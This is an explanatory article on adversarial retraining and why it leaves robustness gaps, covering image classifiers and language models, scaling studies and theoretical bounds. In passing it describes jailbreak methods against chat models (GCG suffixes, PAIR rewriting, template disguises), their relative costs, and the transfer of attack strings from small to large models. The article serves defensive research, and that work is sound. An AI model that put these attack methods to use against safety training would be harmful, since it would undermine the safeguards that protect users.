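# Why retraining on adversarial data leaves gaps in robustness, and which attacks it does not cover

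## What is adversarial retraining, and what does it promise?

Adversarial retraining is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model, add the successful attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and train it again. Researchers mostly call this adversarial training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), counts it among three classes of defence against manipulated inputs that have proved resilient where many others failed. The other two are formal verification and a technique that takes a model's most likely prediction under random noise.

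Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong or breaks its rules. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). A person sees no difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

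Text models have the same weakness. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items into four topics. The classifier placed a sentence about the South African township of Soweto under "World" with 57% confidence. When one letter was changed, turning "mood" into "mooP", it placed the sentence under "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. People sorted the altered texts almost as well as the originals, with their median accuracy falling from 87.49% to 85.71%.

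Random noise does much less harm than changes chosen to fool a model. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a classifier still got half of them right. Changes less than a tenth as large, found by a search against that classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple model that scores an image by multiplying each of its $n$ numbers by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who nudges every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so these tiny nudges add up to a large shift, while random nudges mostly cancel out.

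Any claim that a model withstands attack must therefore specify what the attacker can do. The perturbation set is the set of changes to an input that the defender assumes an attacker can make. For images, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. This limit is a rough proxy for "looks the same to a person". A slightly rotated photograph also looks the same, but rotation can change many pixels by far more than 3% and so fall outside the set.

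### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Adversarial retraining puts the worst loss that an attacker could cause in place of the loss on each clean input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formalise this goal. For $N$ training examples it reads

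$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its correct label, $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation set and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum represents an attacker who picks the allowed change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss on $x_i$ the most. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

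A training step handles the two in turn. It starts with a small batch of images. For each image, the inner search begins at a random point within the allowed limits and works out in which direction each pixel would have to move to raise the loss. It moves every pixel a little way in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

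where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven such moves of size 2, with a total limit of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Then comes the outer update. The training program holds the altered images fixed, attaches their correct labels, and adjusts the weights exactly as ordinary training would. The next batch faces a search against the new weights. Each move of the inner search takes another pass through the network, which is where most of the method's extra cost comes from.

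This might not work, because the inner search could easily get stuck at a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concede that a much stronger attack could still exist where the search does not reach, but their evidence suggests that it would be hard to find with methods of this type.

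The idea took about four years to reach this form. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, who gave adversarial examples their name, mixed such examples into the training data of a small digit classifier, but their method of finding them was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that method with a single step along the gradient, which made it practical to generate attacks throughout training. The min-max formula is older than its best-known paper. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) credits Huang and colleagues with first using it for adversarial training, in 2015, and Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

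### Fixed-set and in-loop retraining

The formula requires the worst attack on the current weights, which change at every step. In practice, developers either collect attacks beforehand and keep them fixed (fixed-set retraining) or search for new attacks against the current model at each stage (in-loop retraining). The fixed set holds the attacks that were most damaging at $\theta_0$, the weights before retraining. Retraining makes the loss on those attacks small, but other attacks that were harmless at $\theta_0$ may work against the new weights.

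In-loop methods differ in how often they refresh their attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes a procedure that works in rounds. Each round adds 200 new attacks on the current model to a growing pool, then trains the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2, a method that refreshes its attacks more often. R2D2 trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each training step draws eight prompts from the pool, strengthens each with five iterations of search against the current model, and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, the procedure resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

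*MIXAT* (2025) introduces a method of the same name for training language models on several kinds of attack at once. It compares versions trained on attacks generated during training with versions trained on fixed attacks, generated beforehand against the original model. For Zephyr-7B, at least one attack in the test suite worked on 12.5% of prompts after training on attacks generated during training, and on 25% after training on fixed ones. For Llama3-8B, the shares were 25% and 52.5%. The test had only 40 prompts, so the Zephyr difference is five prompts, but fixed attacks gave worse results for both models and the gap on Llama3 is wide.

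The training examples also have to come from a search for changes that make the network fail. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on adversarial digits with training on digits that had random noise added within the same size limit. Adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while two versions of training with random noise left it at 86.2% and 90.4%.

### How far the promise reaches

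If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, then by definition no allowed attack on that input succeeds. This is a stronger claim than saying the model resists the attacks that were tried, because it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay inside the set.

In practice, retraining delivers less than this, even against the kinds of attack it trains on. The objective is an average, so it can be low while some inputs remain open to attack. The inner search also only approximates the worst case, and a crude approximation can make the training nearly useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step search and a large limit, the network learned to resist the narrow range of attacks that search produced, but not a multi-step search under the same limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in text. To save time, they generated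 their training attacks in a single pass that changed many letters at once. A more careful search using the same kind of letter change still succeeded on 69.32% of texts, down from 98.16% before retraining.

The training objective contains no term for changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, so two models can reach the same score and behave quite differently on such changes. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. The same network kept much of its accuracy when they measured the size of a change by its total over the image instead of its largest value at any pixel. Protection can therefore extend to changes that training left out, but the objective doesn't require this and it often doesn't happen.

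### Training a language model to refuse

An image classifier has one correct label per picture. A language model that should refuse a harmful request has countless acceptable answers and countless unacceptable ones, and it must also go on being useful. Mazeika and colleagues therefore add up three losses:

$$\underbrace{-\log\left(1-p_\theta(h\mid x')\right)}_{\text{away}}\;\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(r\mid x')}_{\text{toward}}\;\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(u\mid z)}_{\text{usefulness}}$$

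The attacked prompt is $x'$, $h$ is a harmful answer, $r$ is a refusal, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. The "away" term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, from about 2.3 when its probability is 0.9 to about 0.01 when its probability is 0.01. The "toward" term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The last term uses an ordinary request $z$ with a good answer $u$ to keep the model answering such requests properly. Without it, a model could do very well on the other two terms by refusing everything. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) also describes a variant that drops the usefulness data and instead penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour.

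The inner search changes too. For images, it raises the same loss that training lowers. For language models, it looks for the prompt that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, and the model is then trained on that prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this search doesn't look for the prompt that makes the refusal least likely. It may therefore miss a prompt that draws out the same harm in different words.

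A deeper difference concerns the perturbation set. Turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog is not an attack on an image classifier, so it makes sense to consider only small changes to a picture. But a harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever text produced it. Rando and colleagues conclude that attacks on language models have no meaningful bound comparable to the pixel limit. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the kind of promise Mądry and colleagues had in mind. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats a specified family of admissible attacks as a precondition for measuring robustness. A developer can still choose such a family and train on it, but it will include only a small part of what a user can type.

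### The levels at which text can change

The smallest changes are to characters, such as a typo, a missing letter or an extra space. A defender can bound such changes by edit distance, the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Ebrahimi and colleagues, for instance, allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters in a news item and barred any edit that produced another word in the classifier's vocabulary.

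Language models split text into tokens, often words or parts of words, which an attacker can swap, insert or append. The best-studied case is the optimised suffix, a string of tokens, often gibberish to a reader, that a search algorithm builds to go at the end of a request. The possible suffixes are easy to define but too numerous to list, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Swapping whole words raises another difficulty because the text has to keep its meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms of the same part of speech, they could fool a film-review classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

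Changes to whole sentences, such as paraphrase, role-play and persuasion, can alter nearly every word and leave the request intact. No simple distance measure captures these changes, so in practice the training set consists of whatever rewordings a person or another model happens to produce.

A language model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Shifting these numbers slightly gives a perturbation set much like the one for images, with a clear limit and values that the search can adjust in small, continuous steps. Xhonneux and colleagues use this set because searching over tokens takes far more computation. The shifted numbers usually match no real token, so a person typing into a chat window could not carry out the attack. It is useful for defence only if, as hoped, resistance to such shifts carries over to real text.

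### Measuring success

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack works. For classifiers, researchers often report robust accuracy instead, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. When several attacks are available, the worst-case success rate is the share of inputs on which at least one of them works. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on five harmful prompts:

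| Prompt | Attack A | Attack B | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | fails | yes |
| 2 | works | works | yes |
| 3 | fails | fails | no |
| 4 | fails | works | yes |
| 5 | fails | fails | no |
| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 60% |

Each attack succeeds on 40% of prompts, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60%. The combined rate is usually more relevant, because real attackers can try more than one method.

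For language models, testers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues use a separate model as judge and count an attempt as successful if the attacked model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if it did so badly. An earlier, cruder method scans the answer for set phrases, and they found that changing the maximum answer length could shift the success rate under that method by up to 30%. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the set-ups match. A worst-case rate also depends on which attacks were tried. Adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it, so a low rate from a short list of attacks is weak evidence of safety.

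## How well does retraining protect, and how far does the protection carry?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (final version 2025), by Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI and elsewhere, is the fullest controlled test of these two questions on language models. The team retrained models of many sizes against one attack, then tried attacks that differed from it by small steps to see where the protection stopped working.

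### The experiment

Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of ten open language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so differences between them mainly reflect size. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The team also used the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and retrained the models with up to 7 billion. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer with one that picks between two answers, then trained it on 20,000 examples of a task.

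In the six tasks, the models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two conversations showed a more helpful assistant, which showed a more harmless one, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. The tasks differed a lot in difficulty. Pythia models got at least 98% of clean emails right, but the smallest got only 59% right on harmlessness. An attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the input correctly before the attack, so the figures exclude ordinary mistakes.

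All three attacks append a short string of tokens to the prompt. RandomToken draws ten tokens at random and redraws them until the model errs or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also uses ten tokens but needs access to the model's weights, because it uses the gradient of the loss to choose which token to replace at each step. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the most damaging candidates. The team ran BEAST in a weaker and faster setting than the one originally used for jailbreaks.

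Before retraining, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not others. In classifying film reviews, a short GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on the word-length task.

### What retraining achieved

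Howe and colleagues ran the rounds of in-loop retraining described earlier. Attacked inputs made up at most 800 of the 1,000 training examples in each round. Once the pool of attacks exceeded 800, the sampling favoured recent attacks and those that still caused a high loss. They also increased the search behind each attack from 8 steps to 64 during training, because a search of fixed strength soon found almost nothing. To keep total compute roughly equal across model sizes, they ran 60 rounds for the smallest model and 5 for the largest.

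GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks within five rounds of retraining. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against 128 steps of search, twice the maximum used in training. The classifiers' accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of retraining to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round takes more on a bigger network. A large model that started out more robust than a small one stayed more robust throughout retraining, but the gap did not grow.

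### Moving away from the training attack

The mildest change was to swap GCG for BEAST, which also appends a string but finds it differently. After training on GCG, models of all sizes also resisted BEAST, and more retraining kept helping. Howe and colleagues describe this as transfer from a strong attack to a weaker one, and the test was not hard because BEAST was run at a reduced setting. Still, it shows that the models had learned to do more than recognise the strings GCG tends to produce.

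The team next kept GCG's ten-token string but moved it to 90% of the way through the part of the prompt that varies from one input to the next. In a 200-word email, that would be about 20 words before the end. Large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task. Small ones gained more slowly from further retraining, and some stopped gaining at all. Task difficulty mattered as well as model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, even the smallest resisted the moved string on spam, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model did not resist it on harmlessness.

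When the adversarial string was at the very start of the prompt, no model reliably kept its protection. The attack used the same search and the same number of tokens, but the perturbation set used in training did not include strings in that position. The evidence for this result is thinner than for the others. Attacking the start of the prompt takes a lot of compute because the model has to reprocess everything after the altered text, so the team ran the attack only once per model size and stopped at 2.6 billion parameters, whereas the test with the string near the end went up to 6.7 billion. We don't know whether the larger models would have resisted a string at the start, though nothing in the results from the smaller ones suggests that they would.

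Retraining on RandomToken, a weak attack, protected models much less. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models had learned not to change their answers because of a strange ending, while large models could already handle random strings and needed harder examples to improve.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, later reanalyzed the team's public data on four of the tasks, fixing the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10%. On the main task, spam, all 16 runs that had trained on GCG reached it. No model that had trained on RandomToken reached it on any task, at any size or at any point in training, and the lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. At least within the budgets in the data, more RandomToken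 training was not enough to meet the GCG target.

Other experiments from 2026 show protection fading in a similar way for attacks that have nothing to do with suffixes:

- *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests a classifier for text messages that had trained only on messages with extra characters inserted. On five unseen attacks of the same general type, it came within 2.3 points of a version trained on the full range of attacks. The shortfall was 4.0 points when the attack reordered text and 19.8 points when it replaced letters with look-alikes.
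- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank or grade text, such as those behind search results. Stronger training on word swaps gave steadily better resistance to other kinds of swap. Training against swaps chosen by gradient did not reliably help when the attacker injected new content into the text instead.
- *CHASE* (2026) compares two sets of training attacks for a chat model, with everything else held equal. One set came from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The resulting model resisted PAIR well but other attack families much less, and the mean reduction in attack success was 28.6%. A more varied set, which an attacker model had discovered through reinforcement learning, gave 43.2%.

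The size of the loss is hard to predict from any of these. To a human reader, inserting a character and replacing one with a look-alike seem about equally close, but the protection extended to one and largely not to the other.

### When both sides spend more

A success rate depends on how long the attacker is willing to search. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, before and after retraining, and they model the relationship as

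$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\log_{10} C + b,$$

where $p$ is the attack success rate, $C$ is the compute spent on the attack, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and attack. If $a$ were 1, an attacker who spent ten times as much would raise a success rate of 2% to about 17%. There is no point on this curve at which the attack stops working. Retraining makes any given success rate more expensive, and the useful question is by how much.

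The team's answer takes a success rate of 2% as the attacker's goal. For each model they worked out the attack compute per input needed to reach it, and plotted this against the compute spent on retraining, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot with slope $s$ means that

$$A = k\,D^{\,s},$$

where $D$ is the retraining compute, $A$ is what the attacker must then spend, and $k$ sets the height of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling $D$ doubles $A$. The slopes were below 1 at every size plotted, from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. A slope of 0.5, chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, would work out as follows, with both sides starting from one unit of their own spending:

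| Retraining compute | Attacker's compute at slope 1 | Attacker's compute at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |

At slope 0.5, the defender has to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs, and a hundred times as much to raise them tenfold, so the defender's spending grows faster than the attacker's. The tradeoff was even worse for the defender when retraining had not covered the attack.

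Model size changes $k$. As models grew, the lines moved up and to the left, so the same relative compute spent on retraining forced the attacker to use more relative compute. Suppose a bigger model triples $k$ and the slope stays at 0.5. The defender can then force the attacker to use as much relative compute as before with a ninth of the relative retraining compute, because $3 \times \sqrt{1/9} = 1$. The team measured both sides' compute relative to the amount used to pretrain the model, meaning its original training on general text. A step of GCG takes more compute on a larger network, and dividing by pretraining compute removes that effect. When the line moves up, the attacker therefore needs more steps, not just more compute per step.

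Howe and colleagues infer that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, since at every model size they plotted, attackers could offset extra retraining with a proportionally smaller increase in compute. The team's view has also shifted. In October 2024, Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, wrote in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that doubling the retraining compute forced attackers to double theirs, and thought that this balance did not change much with model size. In the published paper, the team is less optimistic about that ratio but more optimistic that increasing model size will help the defender.

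Gleave also pointed out that the defender used orders of magnitude more resources than the attacker in absolute terms. That comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because a developer retrains once, while the attacker needs more resources for each new input. But an attacker who can choose among many inputs may need only one success, and a 2% success rate yields about one in every fifty inputs.

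Canale's reanalysis supports the hopeful half of the finding. The compute needed to bring GCG's success rate on spam down to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. Doubling a model's size multiplied the compute needed to defend it by about 1.5, while its pretraining compute doubled. The defense compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% at 2.6 billion parameters. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for word length was too uncertain to classify.

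Canale acknowledges that the original team gave small models more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated what small models appeared to need. Only the four smallest sizes shared the same number of rounds, and for them the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, too wide to be conclusive. The reanalysis also tests the models on the attack they trained on, so it measures how the effort needed to defend against a known attack changes with model size, but not the effort needed to defend against other attacks.

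### Chat models and cheaper attacks

Howe and colleagues retrained only classifiers, and all their attacks insert a string of tokens. They also attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests, and the larger models resisted better, but they did not retrain any of these chat models. People who attack a chat model can also reword a request or put it in a story, which takes far less computation than a gradient search.

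Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare such attacks by what they cost. Their main measure is the average computation an attacker spends per request by the time half of a set of 200 harmful requests have succeeded, with up to ten attempts at each. They tested released chat models and did no retraining of their own. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and a template attack, which puts the request into one of several ready-made disguises. The share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten attempts was:

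| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, GCG needed 20 times as much compute to reach the halfway mark on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, rising from 20 to 400 trillion arithmetic operations. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much, rising from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little.

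The direction of that conclusion seems right, but both ratios depend on how compute is counted. The figures are raw operation counts, not shares of pretraining compute, so much of the 20-fold rise comes from running a model about 15 times larger. The totals also include a fixed-size judge model that checks each answer. When an attack uses little compute, the judge makes up a large part of the total, which holds the ratio down. Neither problem affects the success rates, which still show a gap. GCG's success rate is 26 points lower against the larger model, and that of templates is 5 points lower.

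The two Qwen3 models provide more direct evidence about retraining, because their developers gave one of them extra safety training by reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. That model became harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but much easier with GCG, whose success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the natural-language prompts in training and the odd token strings that GCG finds. A mismatch would explain why the model didn't improve against GCG, but it does not obviously explain why it got worse. With only one pair of models, it is hard to rule out some other side effect of the extra training.

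The gains also varied by type of harm within that model, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. Reaching the halfway mark with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful answers per unit of computation from the retrained model than from the model without the extra training.

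Later training can also weaken protection. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded on every request against the base version and on 50% of requests after training on example answers. The success rate then rose to 67% after training on human-style preferences and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. None of these stages is adversarial retraining in the strict sense, but a developer who retrains against attacks and then continues training for other purposes runs the same risk.

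An attacker can also avoid some of the extra compute that retraining makes necessary. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for GCG strings on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them against Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and searching longer on the small model raised that rate only slightly. This is far from reliable, but it is well above the 2% that Howe and colleagues took as the attacker's goal, and the search used only a small model's compute. Howe and colleagues' comparison of attack and retraining compute assumes that the attacker searches on the model under attack.

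The study is limited because it used an automated judge to decide what counted as harmful and did not adapt any attack to a particular model's defences. It also ran GCG for only ten steps, compared with 128 in the classifier tests, so GCG's success rates here are better read as lower bounds.

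## Why does training on known attacks leave others uncovered?

During retraining, a developer can measure how much loss the training attack still causes on the training examples. Robustness in use depends on the loss that real attackers cause on new inputs, which is usually higher. The difference can have three causes: attackers may make changes that the perturbation set leaves out, the training examples are only a sample of the inputs the model will receive, and the training attack may miss the worst change even inside the set.

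### Splitting the gap

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the effect of the perturbation set from the effect of the finite sample. Their formula assumes that the worst allowed change is known. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that an attack only approximates the worst case, and that a model may improve on the approximation without becoming safer. With a term for this error, the gap becomes

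$$L_T-\tilde L_S=\underbrace{(L_T-L_S)}_{\text{set gap}}+\underbrace{(L_S-\hat L_S)}_{\text{data gap}}+\underbrace{(\hat L_S-\tilde L_S)}_{\text{search gap}}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations used in training, and $T$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average losses over all inputs the model might receive, when each input is given the worst change in $S$ or $T$, respectively. $\hat L_S$ is the same as $L_S$ but averaged over only the training examples, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss that the training attack actually reaches on those examples.

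The following numbers are invented for illustration. They use the share of images that a classifier gets wrong as the loss.

| Quantity | Images | Change to each image | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde L_S$ | training | the one the training attack finds | 5% |
| $\hat L_S$ | training | the worst in $S$ | 12% |
| $L_S$ | new | the worst in $S$ | 35% |
| $L_T$ | new | the worst in $T$ | 80% |

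The 75-point gap consists of a set gap of 45 points, a data gap of 23 and a search gap of 7. A developer who improved only the search would address the smallest of the three.

The search gap can't be negative, because no search can find an attack worse than the worst case. The set gap is zero when $S$ contains everything the attacker can do. In practice, testers can directly observe only the 5%. Nobody can compute the exact worst case for a large network, so testers use the strongest attack they have, and their measurement leaves out whatever that attack misses.

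### Changes that training never tries

The training objective includes only input changes in $S$, the set of perturbations allowed during training, so the model's errors on other changes don't affect the weight updates. Any protection against them is a side effect of the network using the same weights for every input.

Dai and colleagues' experiments show how erratic this by-product is. They trained one type of image network, ResNet-18, against two kinds of attack. One could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and the other could make a total change (the square root of the summed squares) of at most 0.5. They then added attacks that warp the image slightly or shift its colours. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker may use either the training attack or the added one. In the last column, the attacker may use any of these attacks, as well as larger pixel changes. ImageNette is a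 ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Images and training limit | Training attack only | With warping | With recolouring | With all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 47.47% | 4.38% | 47.47% | 2.48% |
| CIFAR-10, total | 66.65% | 0.76% | 66.52% | 0.33% |
| ImageNette, per pixel | 49.63% | 34.27% | 49.63% | 25.68% |
| ImageNette, total | 84.99% | 1.27% | 72.15% | 0.00% |

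Recolouring did no extra damage to the networks trained on attacks with a per-pixel limit, but warping ruined the CIFAR-10 network and moderately harmed the ImageNette one. A developer who looked only at accuracy against the training attack would have picked the ImageNette network that scored 84.99%, which classified no images correctly against the full range of attacks.

### When protection must carry over

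Dai and colleagues also look for conditions under which the set gap has to be small. They treat a network as a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier that turns those numbers into a score for each class. Their central quantity is the variation of the features across a perturbation set $N$:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

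$N(x)$ contains every version of the input $x$ that the set allows, including $x$ itself. For each input, one takes the two versions whose features lie furthest apart, and then averages that distance over inputs. If $T$ contains $S$, the set gap obeys

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\sigma$ caps how fast the class scores can change as the features change, and $\rho$ caps how fast the loss can change with the scores. The reasoning is short. The worst version of an input in $S$ and the worst version in $T$ both belong to $T(x)$, so on average their features lie no further apart than the variation. The two caps turn that distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

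Suppose that $\rho\sigma$ is 2 and the loss within $S$ is 0.4. With a variation of 0.1, the loss within $T$ can be at most 0.6, which is a useful bound, but with a variation of 5 the bound rises to 10.4. A classifier that gives equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so a bound of 10.4 is too loose to be useful.

A defender who doesn't know $T$ cannot compute $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore ask whether the variation across $S$, which the defender can estimate, limits the variation across $T$. Such a limit requires what they call an expansion function, an increasing function $s$ that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies $s(V(h,S))\ge V(h,T)$ for every feature extractor in the chosen family. The bound then becomes $\rho\,\sigma\,s(V(h,S))$, which a defender can reduce without knowing $T$.

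Whether an expansion function exists depends on the family as well as on the two sets. If $S$ allows no changes, every network has zero variation across $S$ and may have any variation across $T$, so there is no expansion function. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists between pixel changes measured in different ways for linear feature extractors that do not stretch some directions enormously more than others. They have no such proof for neural networks, but when they measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each type of training, the variation across the larger set always stayed under a straight line with a fairly small slope. Those tests covered only changes to pixel values. The relation would fail for warping in a network whose features do not respond to small changes in brightness but respond strongly to changes in position.

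The bound is therefore informative when the attacker's changes are similar enough to the training changes for a modest $s$ to hold and the features barely move. Even then, the defender has to estimate variation with a search, which can underestimate it. Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be quite loose and may poorly predict the loss under unseen attacks.

The idea leads to a training method that helps, which adds the variation across $S$ to the objective as a penalty. For the CIFAR-10 network with a limit on total change, the penalty raised accuracy under warping from 0.76% to 34.40% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. For the network with a per-pixel limit, it raised accuracy against all attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, which still left about seven in eight images misclassified, and lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

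### Too few examples

Even when attackers stay inside $S$, a model that resists attacks on its training examples can fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Their main model has two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and inputs with $d$ coordinates:

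$$x = y\,\theta^\ast + \text{noise},$$

where $\theta^\ast$ is a fixed pattern that the learner has to discover. Its coordinates are about 1 in size, and every coordinate of the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the one in the bound above.)

A worked case shows why attacks change the problem. Take a pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s with $d=10{,}000$ coordinates, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma=5$. Any single coordinate is nearly useless, since the noise is five times the signal. Yet ordinary learning needs only one labelled example. The classifier multiplies that example by a new input, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products. For a new input of the same class, the total is about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it has the right sign more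 than 99% of the time.

An attacker now moves every coordinate of the new input by 0.25 against the sign of the template. The template's coordinates are about 4.1 in size on average, almost entirely because of noise, so the attack lowers the total by about $0.25\times4.1\times10{,}000$, or 10,200. The classifier is then wrong about half the time. If the template is an average of four examples instead of one, much of the noise cancels and the coordinates shrink to about 2.2. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 5,400, and the error rate falls back below 1%.

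Schmidt and colleagues work out how many examples $n$ such a classifier needs as the problem grows. For ordinary learning one is enough at any $d$. For an attacker who can move each coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the number needed lies in the range

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. Below that range one example is still enough. With $\varepsilon$ fixed, a hundred times as many coordinates require roughly ten times as many examples.

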